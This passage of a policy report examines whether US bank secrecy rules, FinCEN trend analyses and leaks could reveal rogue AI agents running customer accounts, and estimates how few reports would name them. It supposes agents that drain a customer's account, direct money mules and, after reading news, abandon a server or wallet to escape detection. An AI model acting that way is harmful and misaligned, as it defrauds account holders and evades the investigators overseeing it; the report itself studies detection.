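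The AI Security Institute would have to start with the British FIU, which is part of the National Crime Agency. To get American reports, the British unit would have to ask FinCEN through the Egmont channel, and it would need FinCEN's consent before passing anything on. A request for every report that might involve an AI agent would be much broader than the case-by-case exchange the channel exists for. If each country's analysts searched their own reports for the same signs, they could compare results without exchanging the reports.

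### The break-in at FinCEN in November 2026

On November 24, 2026, FinCEN disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to "a limited subset of its systems". It had taken some systems offline as a precaution. The next day, Otto (2026) reported in *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* that FinCEN had not named the systems or said how the intruder got in, how long the intrusion lasted, or whether anyone had taken or altered data.

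Greig (2026) reported in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* that, according to a FinCEN spokesperson, investigators believed there was no evidence of a breach of the BSA database or the database of company owners. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had joined the investigation. This early finding could change. Even if it holds, the incident may make FinCEN more cautious about giving new agencies access.

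Several days earlier, banks had begun to have trouble filing reports. The service that institutions use to send FinCEN large batches of reports stopped working on November 18, according to *FinCEN hack* (Constantin, 2026). FinCEN hasn't confirmed that the intrusion caused the outage. Its filing website stayed open, although some services there might be unavailable, as did a hotline for urgent information about suspicious activity.

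FinCEN let institutions that used the batch service file reports due between November 18 and December 29 as late as December 30. In its order, FinCEN referred to a service disruption and didn't mention an attack. On November 25, four banking regulators promised, subject to conditions, not to penalise banks for reports that the disruption had delayed (Newsroom America, *US Bank Regulators Pledge No Enforcement Over BSA Reporting Failures*, 2026). Banks must still monitor transactions.

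Because of the delay, a bank may now file a SAR due on November 18 as late as December 30. That report would normally concern activity the bank recognised as suspicious around October 19, about ten weeks earlier. Axios reported in October that major banks were finding AI agents in customers' accounts. Large banks file the most reports and are probably the main users of the batch service. If any of them decided to report such an agent that autumn, an analyst searching FinCEN's database in early December might not find the report yet.

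## What the confidentiality rules forbid and what they leave open

Officials who search the SAR database may not tell the public which reports they find there, and the banks that filed the reports may not confirm that they exist. But the law protects only the report, not the events it describes, so a bank that finds an AI agent in a customer's account can talk about the agent in public, within limits, as long as it doesn't reveal whether it filed a report.

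### The ban on disclosure

The Code of Federal Regulations prohibits a bank and its directors and employees from disclosing a SAR or "any information that would reveal the existence of a SAR". The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *Compliance, exemptions, and summons authority*, extends the ban to former staff and contractors. FinCEN's *Disclosure Prohibited* describes a similar duty for money services businesses, which include most crypto exchanges.

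A bank may show a report to FinCEN, law enforcement agencies and the regulators that check its compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act. It may also share the report within its corporate group where FinCEN allows this. None of these exceptions lets anyone tell a person involved in the transaction that the bank has reported it.

Officials may disclose a report only when their duties under the Act require it. FinCEN's *Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports*, which explains the rule as revised in 2010, gives examples such as answering a grand jury subpoena or a request from an appropriate congressional committee. Talking to the media isn't one of those duties. If a FinCEN analyst found a dozen reports that seemed to describe the same AI agent, they could alert the FBI but not a journalist or a university researcher.

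Private parties can't get a report through the courts either. A bank that receives a subpoena for a SAR must refuse, cite the rule and notify FinCEN. FinCEN's *SAR Confidentiality Reminder for Internal and External Counsel of Financial Institutions* (2012) reported that more and more people were trying to get SARs for use in lawsuits. FinCEN had already declined to create a procedure for banks to show SAR information privately to a judge. FINRA's *Confidentiality Requirements for Suspicious Activity Reports* tells arbitrators in disputes with stockbrokers not to ask to see such documents privately, even to decide whether the rule covers them. So a customer who sued the bank after an agent emptied their account might obtain the login records but not the report.

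The public also cannot get suspicious activity reports through freedom-of-information requests, because the statute in FindLaw's *Availability of reports* exempts them from federal and state disclosure laws. The exemption covers "search" as well as disclosure, so FinCEN could probably refuse even a request to count the reports that mention AI agents.

A bank may not reveal that it has *not* filed a SAR, either. FinCEN explains why with the example of a lawsuit over three companies, A, B and C, where the bank has filed a SAR only on A. If the bank handed over its papers on B and C, including its decisions not to report them, but refused to do the same for A, the refusal would reveal that it had filed a SAR on A. A reporter who asks whether a bank has filed a SAR on an AI agent should therefore get the same refusal either way, and can't infer anything from it.

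FinCEN's *Maintaining the Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2010) lists the penalties for an unauthorised disclosure as a civil fine of up to $100,000 and a criminal fine of up to $250,000, five years in prison, or both. A bank whose weak controls led to the disclosure could pay up to $25,000 more for each day the weakness continued. The civil amounts have since risen with inflation. eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table* gives a range of $71,545 to $286,184 for willful violations of the Act and $1,430 for a single negligent one. According to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*, these amounts still apply in 2026 because a government shutdown stopped publication of the price data needed to adjust them. A large bank could easily afford such fines. The possible prison sentence for the individual employee is a stronger deterrent.

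### Why the reports are secret

FinCEN gives several reasons for the secrecy. Disclosure could warn suspects, discourage banks from filing, and endanger the people who file.

Disclosing a SAR can warn a suspect even when the suspect is an AI agent. An agent that can read the news could learn from a published report which server or wallet had exposed it, and stop using it. The agent's legal status doesn't create a loophole, because since 2010 the rule has barred disclosure to anyone outside the exceptions. A bank employee therefore may not mention a SAR in a support chat, even if only software is reading the messages.

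These reasons for confidentiality are weaker for totals. Publishing the number of reports on AI agents in a year wouldn't reveal to any particular agent or customer that a bank had reported them, and it wouldn't expose any member of staff.

### The facts behind a report

The rule exempts "the underlying facts, transactions, and documents upon which a SAR is based". FINRA lists account statements, wire records, account-opening documents and emails discussing the activity as such material. FinCEN wrote in 2010 that the SAR secrecy rules allow institutions to disclose it for any purpose, as long as it doesn't reveal a SAR and nobody involved in the transaction learns of one.

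The exception doesn't cover documents that a bank creates to decide whether to report. Courts have kept draft SARs and internal memos secret, in some cases even when the bank never filed. This could matter for agents, because a list of logins may mean little until somebody interprets it. If the only document that identifies the customer as software is an investigator's memo on whether to file a SAR, the bank can release the logins but probably not the memo.

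FinCEN's *Cross-Border Information Sharing by Financial Institutions and SAR Confidentiality* (September 5, 2025) offers a partial way around this. The guidance encourages American banks to share information with foreign ones and lists material that a bank can typically share without revealing a SAR, including alerts from monitoring systems, IP addresses, locations and device identification numbers. The list also includes analysis that doesn't address whether the activity is suspicious or imply that the bank has made a decision about a SAR. A bank could therefore share a paper by its technical staff on why they think software operated an account, if the paper didn't discuss whether the activity was suspicious.

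Under the guidance, banks can share information directly with foreign institutions, while FIUs mostly exchange it case by case. An American bank that traced an agent's payments to a British payment firm could send that firm the agent's IP address and login times. Sharing is voluntary, and the guidance covers only sharing outside section 314(b), the provision that protects banks from lawsuits. According to Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026), section 314(b) can cover a foreign institution only if the Bank Secrecy Act requires that institution to have an anti-money-laundering program. Many foreign firms have no such duty, so a bank that shares information with them does so at its own legal risk.

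On September 2, 2026, FinCEN and four banking regulators issued a joint statement explaining how the exception applies to conversations with customers (NCUA, 2026). Banks and others had complained during a consultation on payment fraud that staff didn't know what they could tell a customer once a SAR was possible. The regulators answered that staff may discuss suspicious transactions with the customer and with third parties, including the dates, amounts and parties. Staff may also tell a customer that the bank is closing an account because of suspected fraud.

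The bank may do all this even if a reasonable person who knows the reporting system could work out that it had probably filed a SAR. The regulators' other examples include explaining why the bank rejected a deposit and warning customers that they may be acting as money mules.

So a bank could tell the retired teacher in the earlier example that software seems to be logging in to their account from a data centre every half hour, and ask whether they use an AI assistant. It could also warn a money mule that the employer who recruited them online may not be a person.

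The joint statement didn't change the law. The regulators wrote it with customer service in mind. They mention other banks as an example of third parties but don't limit the term to them, and their reasoning doesn't exclude the press. Still, a bank that relied on the statement to publish its findings would go beyond any example in it.

### Three things a bank might publish

Suppose a bank finds AI agents running 40 of its accounts, closes the accounts, and files a SAR on each. Its press office proposes three announcements.

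**"We filed 40 reports on AI agents"** is the riskiest statement. FinCEN treats anything that affirmatively states that a bank has filed a SAR as confidential, and read literally, this sentence does that. But FinCEN also tells banks to distinguish between information that could alert someone involved in a transaction and "certain types of statistical or abstract information" that may indicate that a bank has filed SARs. A total alone, from a bank with millions of customers, would alert nobody. The Bank Policy Institute set a partial precedent by publishing the total number of SARs that 19 large banks filed in 2017, though not the number for each bank.

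FinCEN's example of statistical information is the summary a bank gives its board of directors. FinCEN advises caution even with these summaries, because a court might later order the bank to produce the board minutes.

The total could also reveal whom the bank reported when combined with other facts. If the bank had told 40 customers that it was closing their accounts because an AI agent was running them, and then announced a total of 40 reports, each of those customers could infer that the bank had reported them. A bank also may not reveal that it hasn't filed a report, so a bank that published the total every quarter might break the rule the first time the total was zero.

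The better reading of the rule probably permits a bank to publish a bare total in some circumstances, but a cautious lawyer would tell the bank to ask FinCEN first. Having an industry association publish one combined figure for many banks would be safer.

Customer privacy law does not prevent this announcement. The main federal statute, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, restricts how banks disclose consumers' nonpublic personal information to outsiders. The regulations under it do not count aggregate data without personal identifiers, such as a total, as personal information. The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 limits what federal agencies can obtain from banks and has little to do with what banks publish.

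**"We closed 40 accounts run by AI agents."** SAR secrecy allows a bank to announce this because the statement describes the bank's own actions and doesn't mention reports. Readers may guess that the bank also filed SARs, but under the 2025 guidance and the 2026 statement, the possibility of such a guess doesn't make a fact secret. The bank would need to be more careful if it had publicly said that it closes accounts only after filing a SAR, since the number of closures would then reveal how many accounts it had reported. Privacy law allows the announcement for the same reason as before.

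The bank would also have to be able to defend the words "run by AI agents", which is difficult when executives admit they struggle to tell agents from customers. It could instead write "accounts that software appeared to operate", although this would also cover simpler programs.

The number of agent-run accounts that banks close is at least as useful as the number of reports for estimating how common such accounts are, because a bank may file several reports on one account or one report on several accounts. Researchers would therefore lose little if banks published how many agent-run accounts they had found but never how many SARs they had filed on agents.

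The bank could give an anonymised description of the teacher's account, including the half-hourly logins, the three-second answers in the support chat and the stray instruction about server credit. The SAR confidentiality rules allow this if the bank writes the description from its ordinary account records and doesn't copy the SAR's narrative.

Privacy is more of a problem here. FinCEN wrote that banks may disclose underlying facts for any purpose, but added that it was not addressing their other duties to protect information. Leaving out a person's name may not be enough. A retired teacher who lost $9,400 in 46 transfers during September would certainly recognise a description of those losses, and a relative could too.

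However, the details that identify the teacher are mostly different from those that identify the agent. If the bank omitted the occupation and the dates and rounded the sum, a reader could still tell from the support chat that a language model was probably involved.

The technical identifiers are the exception. Other banks could search their records for the agent's IP address or crypto wallet, but anyone with a wallet address can look up all its transactions on the public blockchain. If the wallet turned out to belong to the customer, publishing its address would have exposed part of the customer's finances. The bank could send these details privately to other banks and leave them out of the public version.

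The bank could also ask the customer for permission, which the privacy regulations allow. A customer who lost money to an agent may well want others to hear about it. The Act protects only individuals who use a bank for personal or household purposes, so it doesn't apply to a company that let an agent run its finances. But the bank's contract with the company, or state law, might still require confidentiality.

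### Tipping off in other countries

American law forbids revealing a SAR whether or not this harms anyone. Some other countries punish a disclosure only if it threatens an investigation.

| | What a reporting institution must keep secret | Must the disclosure threaten an investigation? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A SAR, and anything that would reveal that one does or doesn't exist | No |
| United Kingdom | That someone has made a report, or that an investigation is under way or under consideration | Yes |
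| European Union | That information has gone or will go to the FIU, or that a money-laundering analysis is or may be under way | No |
| Australia | That the institution has made or must make a report, and related information | Yes |

In Britain, section 333A of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it an offence for someone in a regulated business to reveal a report if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years. A person who neither knew nor suspected that the disclosure was likely to have this effect has not committed the offence.

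Australia narrowed its ban on March 31, 2025, when amendments to its Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act took effect. An institution now commits the offence only if the disclosure would, or could reasonably be expected to, prejudice an investigation.

The EU's current rule, in Article 39 of its 2015 anti-money-laundering directive, has no such test. It forbids disclosure to the customer or other third persons, with listed exceptions such as the authorities. A regulation that applies from July 2027 will also forbid a business from revealing that it is assessing, or has assessed, a transaction as possibly suspicious. Under that regulation, a bank in the EU could probably still announce that it had closed 40 accounts, but would have to be careful about saying it had investigated them.

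A British or Australian bank could announce "We filed 40 reports on AI agents" with little risk under these rules, because a total would hardly ever harm an investigation. Describing a single case while the police were still tracing the money would be riskier, though that risk should diminish once the investigation is over. The American ban has no time limit, so a SAR filed on an agent in 2025 will still be secret in 2045, even if the agent stopped running years earlier.

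The difference also allows a rough check on whether secrecy rules are the main reason banks say so little about AI agents. If they were, British and Australian banks should be noticeably more open than American ones, but the best-known report of agents in customers' accounts, the Axios story, came from people at American banks.

### What else keeps banks quiet

The American secrecy rule is why the public hasn't seen a SAR about an AI agent and why a bank won't discuss whether it has filed one. Privacy law explains why banks withhold details about particular customers, but neither it nor the secrecy rule explains why they publish so little about the agents themselves.

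Fear of liability probably explains more of the silence. Banks have immunity for what they tell the government in a SAR, but not for what they publish. A customer who recognised their account in a description could sue, and so could a software company if the bank wrongly blamed its product. It is also unclear when a statistic becomes a forbidden disclosure, and an employee who publishes a statistic gains nothing even if it turns out to be allowed.

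A broker might also falsely claim SAR confidentiality to avoid producing documents. FINRA tells parties to arbitration that they can complain if this happens, though its guidance doesn't show how often it does.

Disclosure could also embarrass a bank. A bank that announced it had found 40 agent-run accounts would be admitting that the agents had got past its controls, and customers would wonder how many more it had missed. The banks best at detecting agents would report the highest numbers, so they might look the worst.

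No general rule requires a bank to tell the public about AI agents that use its accounts. By statute, FinCEN must publish information on threat patterns and trends at least twice a year, including descriptions of emerging money-laundering techniques. It is therefore free to publish a general finding about AI agents, and SAR secrecy doesn't explain why it hasn't.

The lack of a duty to publish is probably the most important of these reasons, because it makes silence the easy choice even for a bank with little to fear. This fits the behavior of the Axios sources, who described agents in customers' accounts but withheld their own names. Revealing a SAR is illegal whether or not the source is named, so they were probably less worried about SAR secrecy than about their employers' reactions. But anonymity makes punishment less likely, so legal caution may have played some part.

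### What whistleblowers can report

An employee who believes that a bank should tell the public about AI agents has little protection if they do so themselves. FinCEN's whistleblower program is for people who report violations of the law. Under FinCEN's proposed rule, *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026), they can report violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, US sanctions and a few related laws to the Treasury, the Justice Department or their employer. If a report leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected.

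Such a program could reveal some hidden cases. If a bank found an agent laundering money and deliberately didn't file a SAR, it would violate the Bank Secrecy Act, and an employee could report the violation, anonymously if they wished. FinCEN proposes that certain insiders wait 120 days before submitting a tip if they want an award. This would give firms time to act on what their own audit and compliance programs find, but an agent could move its money many times during the wait.

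But if the bank had filed correct SARs on all 40 accounts and told nobody else, there would be no violation to report. The proposed rule would forbid employers to stop staff from contacting the Treasury or the Justice Department about possible violations. It wouldn't prevent employers from enforcing confidentiality agreements against staff who talked to anyone else about an unusual account.

FinCEN can also invite tips on a particular subject. In September 2026 it asked for information on Iran-related illicit finance, and it later translated the request into seven languages, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Issues Seven Foreign-Language Translations of Iran Whistleblower Bulletin* (2026). It could issue a similar bulletin about money laundering by AI agents, but awards would still require a violation of one of the listed laws.

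Protection against retaliation depends on which kind of institution the employer is. The program's protections cover, for example, an employee of a crypto exchange who gives certain information to Congress. They don't cover employees of insured banks and credit unions, who must rely on separate statutes. These protections don't make it legal to give a SAR to a journalist, as the source of the FinCEN Files leak did. An employee who described an agent's activity to a journalist without mentioning any report could stay within the SAR rule, but the bank might still fire them.

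Federal whistleblower law protects government employees who give an inspector general evidence of a violation, gross mismanagement or a specific danger to public safety. It doesn't protect public disclosures that a statute specifically forbids, such as publishing a SAR. If a FinCEN analyst found signs of a rogue AI agent across many reports and superiors ignored the evidence, the analyst could take the matter to the Treasury's inspector general, who would also have to keep the reports secret.

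## How patterns in the reports have reached the public before

Although SARs are secret, some of what banks write in them reaches the public every year. FinCEN publishes statistics, issues alerts about new schemes, and writes trend analyses, which count and describe the reports on one subject without revealing any single report. Prosecutors bring cases that began with a SAR, usually without mentioning it. In 2020, journalists published findings from a large leak of SARs. A pattern involving AI agents would probably have to become public in one of these ways.

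### Statistics, alerts and prosecutions

The yearly statistics contain the least detail and have no category for AI agents. FinCEN also counts outcomes, such as the 5,957 people the FBI arrested in fiscal 2025 in cases tied to BSA reports. A money mule who worked for an AI agent could be among them, but no one could tell from the total.

An alert describes a scheme and its warning signs, often without giving the number of reports. Daniels (2024) told the House of Representatives that FinCEN's analysts use SARs to write an alert, banks respond by filing SARs that include the alert's key term, and the analysts then study those new SARs. This process can't start until someone notices the scheme.

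A prosecution can reveal a single case in detail, but the public seldom learns whether a SAR led to it. SARs can't serve as direct evidence in court, according to *Suspicious activity reports explained*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), so prosecutors rely on the bank records behind them. The public learned of the SAR on the chiropractor because FinCEN chose to publicise the case. A prosecution also needs a defendant. If the police traced an AI agent's money to a mule, the court papers might describe orders from an unknown employer, and nobody would need to establish whether that employer was a person.

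### How long a trend analysis takes

The public is most likely to learn how many SARs concern AI agents from FinCEN's trend analyses. Section 6206 of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 requires FinCEN to publish threat patterns at least twice a year. In its review of fiscal 2025, FinCEN lists ten alerts, advisories and notices but only two trend analyses, one on fentanyl and one on Chinese money laundering networks. If FinCEN continues to publish only the minimum, a study of AI agents would have to replace one on another subject.

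The titles and dates of FinCEN's *Financial Trend Analyses* show how long each took to appear after the period it covered. The quickest of the ransomware studies took three and a half months. A study of identity fraud in 2021 took two years, and one on the use of cryptocurrency in online child sexual exploitation took slightly longer. Most of the others took between eight and fifteen months.

Banks also need time to file. In the reports leaked in 2020, the median time from the start of the suspicious activity to the SAR was 166 days, according to ICIJ. Those reports aren't a representative sample, but they give a rough idea of the full delay. At that pace, if suspicious activity began in mid-July 2025, a bank would have reported it at the end of December, just in time for the two most recent analyses. The public would have read about it in August or September 2026, more than a year after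 the activity began.

### Three subjects that FinCEN has counted

In a crypto investment scam, criminals pose as romantic partners, friends or business contacts and persuade victims to put money into fake investments. The Secret Service and the Justice Department already knew about these scams when FinCEN (2023) issued its alert on September 8, 2023. In it, FinCEN cited material from the Secret Service and a case in which the Justice Department had seized over $112 million. FinCEN asked banks to mark their reports with the key term "FIN-2023-PIGBUTCHERING", after "pig butchering", a common name for the scam.

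About three years later, on September 3, 2026, FinCEN published an analysis of 33,904 reports involving about $12.7 billion. The count begins on the day of the alert, which suggests that analysts selected reports by the key term. If so, they left out anything banks had reported before the term existed. A count based on a key term for AI agents would likewise miss reports from 2025 and 2026 unless someone searched for them another way.

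The number of scam reports grew by 10.9% a month, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN identifies nearly $13B in suspected crypto investment scams* (2026). Some of this growth may have occurred because more banks had learned to use the term. The Record's *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports* describes the $12.7 billion total as stolen, but FinCEN describes it as activity tied to suspected scams. FinCEN warns in its other analyses that such totals can include attempted payments and transfers between accounts.

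About 1,300 institutions filed the reports, and each typically saw only one phase of a scam, according to The Record. PYMNTS's *FinCEN Says Stopping Crypto Scams Means Catching How Customers Fund Them* (2026) explains that banks often saw the beginning, when customers emptied their savings, cashed in retirement accounts and borrowed against their homes. The shared label let analysts connect the phases afterwards. An agent's activity could be split the same way, with its income at a payment firm and its spending at a crypto exchange, but the two reports would share no label. Scam victims can also eventually tell the bank what happened, while the clients of an agent that does honest freelance work have no reason to complain.

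FinCEN published an advisory on human smuggling in 2014, then issued an alert in January 2023 in response to an increase in smuggling at the border with Mexico. FinCEN's *Human Smuggling* (2026) appeared in August 2026, more than three and a half years after the alert. It covers 67,540 reports in which filers had used the key term, ticked the form's box for human smuggling, or both.

The number of reports fell from 29,266 in 2024 to 11,018 in 2025. Illegal crossings of the southwest border also fell over roughly the same time, and in May 2025 they were 93% lower than a year earlier. This makes it more likely that the decline in reports reflects a real decline in smuggling. Nobody has a comparable outside measure for agent-run accounts, so if reports about them doubled, an analyst would find it hard to tell whether there were more agents or bank staff had become more alert.

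A handful of companies produced most of the smuggling reports. Money services businesses filed 65,238 of them, with three businesses filing 86% of those and one alone filing 27,879. Many of their reports used similar language, and 59% cited the lack of a verifiable family connection between sender and recipient as a reason for filing. One company's instructions to its staff can therefore change the national total. If a large payment firm told its staff to look for AI agents, the first official count might mostly cover that firm's customers.

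FinCEN also described some individual cases without naming anyone. In one, a person repeatedly exchanged Canadian dollars for US dollars, asked a bank teller whether the tax authorities might be watching, and sent over $250,000 to somebody under indictment for smuggling. These details are about as specific as the support chat in the invented case of the retired teacher, so a trend analysis could include a recognisable description of an AI agent.

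Ransomware is software that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment. The victim is usually the first to notice, because the criminals have to reveal the attack to get paid. FinCEN received its first reports on ransomware in 2013 and issued an advisory in 2020. An analysis it published on October 15, 2021 covered 635 reports and $590 million in suspicious activity from the first half of that year. According to the law firm O'Melveny, this was the first analysis under section 6206.

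The most recent study in the series, FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), covers 7,395 reports on 4,194 incidents. Analysts searched for variations of the word "ransomware" and then checked every filing for errors, duplicates and false positives. So FinCEN doesn't always depend on a special code, and it will check thousands of reports on a subject it cares about. The hypothetical search for agents described earlier would flag far more reports, and 7,395 is about 15% of that number.

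The word search worked because nearly everyone calls ransomware by the same name, but many filers left out useful details. Only 42% of the reports indicated how the criminals communicated with their victims, and 429 didn't name the type of ransomware. Reports about AI agents would probably have larger gaps, since banks have less experience with agents.

### Deepfakes and borrowed identities

Deepfake fraud is the best precedent for detecting a new use of AI through SARs. FinCEN (2024) wrote in its November alert that, from 2023 onward, it had seen more reports describing suspected deepfakes. Filers had no key term for deepfakes yet, so analysts must have recognised the pattern from the filers' own descriptions, probably with help from the law enforcement information and public reporting that FinCEN also used.

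Banks often found the fakes by rechecking the documents a customer had used to open the account. Sometimes the customer's photograph matched one in an online gallery of AI-generated faces. Banks noticed other accounts through signs such as an IP address that didn't fit the customer or coordinated activity among several similar accounts. These signs could also expose an agent that ran many accounts. But if an agent uses a real customer's login, there is no fake photograph for staff to find.

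Two years after the alert, FinCEN does not appear to have published a count of deepfake reports, even though a key term makes them easy to find, fraud is an official priority, and the victims are identifiable. An analysis can therefore take years to appear even under favorable conditions, and readers can infer little from the lack of a published count about how many reports FinCEN holds.

North Korea's remote IT workers resemble rogue agents more closely. They use stolen or borrowed identities to get jobs at foreign companies, do real work online, and send their wages to the North Korean government. Their employers never meet them, and their pay often goes through accounts in other people's names. A rogue agent doing freelance work could look much the same to a bank.

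The State Department, the Treasury and the FBI publicly warned companies about North Korean IT workers in May 2022. Prosecutors have since convicted Americans who helped them, for example by keeping company laptops at home so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. It isn't clear what part SARs played. The most recent North Korea advisory on FinCEN's list of key terms dates from November 2017, and the list has no term for IT workers. As of June 2026, FinCEN's list of trend analyses doesn't include one about them either.

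Banks may well have filed useful reports on the workers or their helpers, and investigators may have used them without saying so. But the public learned about the scheme from warnings and court cases, and no count of the SARs was published. The North Korean workers were also easier to pursue than a rogue agent would be. Paying them can violate sanctions, so a bank that discovered one of them had a clear reason to file, and prosecutors could charge their helpers in the United States.

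| Subject | Who seems to have noticed first | How FinCEN found the reports | Time from alert or advisory to a published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto investment scams | Law enforcement | Apparently by key term | 3 years |
| Human smuggling | Probably border authorities | Key term or box on the form | Over 3½ years from the 2023 alert |
| Ransomware | Victims | A search for the word, in the latest analysis | About 1 year |
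| Deepfake fraud | Banks | Filers' descriptions, before there was a key term | No count found after 2 years |
| North Korean IT workers | Unclear, but US agencies warned about them in 2022 | No key term | No count found |

### What the counted subjects have in common

A searchable label makes counting much easier. FinCEN's *Elder Financial Exploitation* covers 155,415 reports, far too many to find by reading narratives, so analysts selected them by a key term and a box on the form. An ordinary word can also be enough if filers agree on it, as happened with ransomware. AI agents have neither an official label nor an agreed word, although FinCEN could create a key term just by issuing an alert.

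Reports can reveal a pattern even when there are no identifiable victims. Victims helped banks recognise crypto scams, but in the smuggling reports the customers were often the people paying the smugglers. In nearly 7% of those reports from money services businesses, the customer admitted that the money was meant to help smuggle a friend or relative into the United States. FinCEN has also analysed Iran's shadow banking, a network that moves money to evade sanctions, where no individual customer would have complained of a theft.

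FinCEN sometimes starts with a group of people rather than a particular crime. In December 2022, for example, it published an analysis of financial activity by Russian oligarchs. It could similarly study agent-run accounts as a group without first deciding which had been used to break the law.

Official interest best explains which subjects FinCEN counts. Cybercrime, fraud and human smuggling are all on the government's June 2021 list of priorities, and the Russian oligarchs became a priority after the invasion of Ukraine. Official interest may also affect how quickly FinCEN publishes. Its analysis of Iranian shadow banking used SARs filed as late as July 2025, according to Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity*. FinCEN published that analysis in October 2025, while the administration was pursuing a policy of "maximum pressure" on Iran. It had published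 the smuggling and crypto analyses about eight months after the last reports they covered.

FinCEN can also drop a priority. In February 2024, it issued an alert with a key term for the financing of violence by Israeli settlers against Palestinians in the West Bank. It rescinded the alert on January 29, 2025, nine days after a new administration took office. The banks' reports remain in the database, but a public analysis of them is now much less likely.

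Officials have not yet publicly shown this interest in rogue agents. If FinCEN issued an alert about them in January 2027 and then worked at the pace of the crypto case, it would publish a count in about January 2030. At the pace of the 2021 ransomware analysis, the count could appear in early 2028. Officials who considered the matter urgent could have a count sooner, because most of the delay comes before or after analysts search the reports for a key term.

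All these comparisons rely on what FinCEN chose to publish. FinCEN also writes confidential analyses for other agencies, and the public can't tell whether any concern AI agents. The public has seen a large amount of such confidential material only once, through a leak.

### The FinCEN Files

On September 20, 2020, BuzzFeed News, ICIJ and their partners began publishing the FinCEN Files, an investigation based on more than 2,100 leaked SARs. The leak ran to 22,000 pages, according to BuzzFeed News' *The FinCEN Files By The (Very Big) Numbers*. ICIJ's *About the FinCEN Files investigation* describes how more than 400 journalists in 88 countries spent 16 months organising and analysing the documents. They extracted details of more than 200,000 transactions from narratives and spreadsheets, and some of the spreadsheets had no narrative attached.

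The reports covered more than $2 trillion in payments between 1999 and 2017 that banks had considered suspicious. The journalists found that large banks kept moving money for suspected criminals even after the authorities had fined them for earlier failures. Deutsche Bank's monitoring system flagged an anonymous British shell company a dozen times, but the bank still processed $2.6 billion for the company and filed no SAR for years, until a separate scandal exposed it. As ICIJ notes, a SAR records a bank's concern and doesn't establish that anyone committed a crime.

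In half of the leaked reports, the bank lacked information about at least one of the entities behind the transactions. In 160 reports, the bank had asked for more information about a company and received no answer. An unidentified owner is weak evidence of a rogue agent, because human criminals with shell companies have prompted reports like this for years.

The 2,100 reports were less than 0.02% of the more than 12 million SARs filed between 2011 and 2017. Officials had gathered them for congressional investigations into Russian interference in the 2016 election and for law enforcement requests, so the leak mostly contained reports on people investigators were already looking into. A similar leak today would probably include an AI agent only if an investigator was already interested in the agent or in the person whose name it used.

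Even a random leak would probably reveal nothing about agents. Suppose again that 500 of the 4.8 million SARs filed in a year concern agent-run accounts. A leak of 2,100 SARs chosen at random from that year would have about a one-in-five chance of including any of the 500, and even then the filer might have described the activity as an ordinary account takeover.

The leak revealed that FinCEN's analysts write about patterns for readers inside the government, in publications such as Kleptocracy Weekly. If analysts have noticed AI agents, they could have described them in a similar publication without telling the public. Such a publication would be easier to find in a leak than one SAR among millions.

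The source was Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, a senior adviser at FinCEN. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York reports in *Former Senior FinCEN Employee Sentenced To Six Months In Prison* that Edwards saved thousands of files to a flash drive and sent a reporter photographs of SARs over an encrypted app. The reporter's news organisation used them in about 12 articles between October 2017 and October 2018, when agents arrested Edwards. The larger investigation appeared almost two years after the arrest.

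Edwards pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and in June 2021 a federal judge sentenced Edwards to six months in prison and three years of supervised release. Edwards entered prison that September and left on January 24, 2022, about a month earlier than expected, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The sentence was far below the five-year maximum for disclosing a SAR, but an analyst thinking of leaking reports about AI agents would still have to expect a criminal conviction and the end of a government career.

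ICIJ's *As reforms sparked by FinCEN Files roll out a year on* reports that many people credited the FinCEN Files investigation with driving reforms of money-laundering rules around the world. The Biden administration asked Congress for another $64 million for FinCEN, partly to help build a register of company owners. That register no longer covers US companies.

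## What public silence shows, and what would produce a signal

FinCEN has published no count or description of suspicious activity reports about rogue agents. There may be few or no such agents, or there may be many that the reporting system hides. The more likely the public would be to hear about rogue agents if they existed, the more strongly the silence suggests that there are few or none.

### From 1,000 accounts to a handful of sightings

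Suppose that rogue agents run 1,000 accounts. Of these, 60% are at institutions that must file reports, and the rest are self-hosted wallets. Monitoring raises an alert on 20% of the accounts at reporting institutions, and staff file a report on 30% of the accounts with alerts. These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them. They give

1,000 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 36 reports,

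or about one in 133,000 of the 4.8 million reports that American institutions file in a year. If one filer in ten names an AI agent, three or four sightings remain.

Figures for elder financial exploitation, a better-known problem, suggest that 36 may be too many. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Financial institutions report widespread elder financial abuse*, institutions filed 63,500 reports of such exploitation in 2017, against an estimated 3.5 million incidents. That is about 1.8%, half the 3.6% assumed here for rogue agents, even though elder exploitation has human victims and its own box on the form. The comparison is loose because some elder exploitation, such as a relative stealing cash from a drawer, leaves no trace at a bank.

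Because the percentages are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the number of sightings, but some are more uncertain than others. The table varies one percentage at a time, within a range that seems plausible, and keeps the others at their starting values.

| Step | Starting value | Range | Sightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts at reporting institutions | 60% | 30% to 90% | 1.8 to 5.4 |
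| Those accounts that raise an alert | 20% | 5% to 60% | 0.9 to 11 |
| Accounts with alerts that lead to a report | 30% | 4% to 60% | 0.5 to 7 |
| Reports that name an AI agent | 10% | 1% to 80% | 0.4 to 29 |

The 4% is roughly the share of all alerts that led to a report in the Bank Policy Institute's survey. The naming step has the widest range, so it matters most. It could be as low as 1% while nothing on the form prompts filers to think of software, and very high if the form required an answer. 1,000 rogue accounts would produce 0.006 sightings with every step at the bottom of its range and about 260 with every step at the top.

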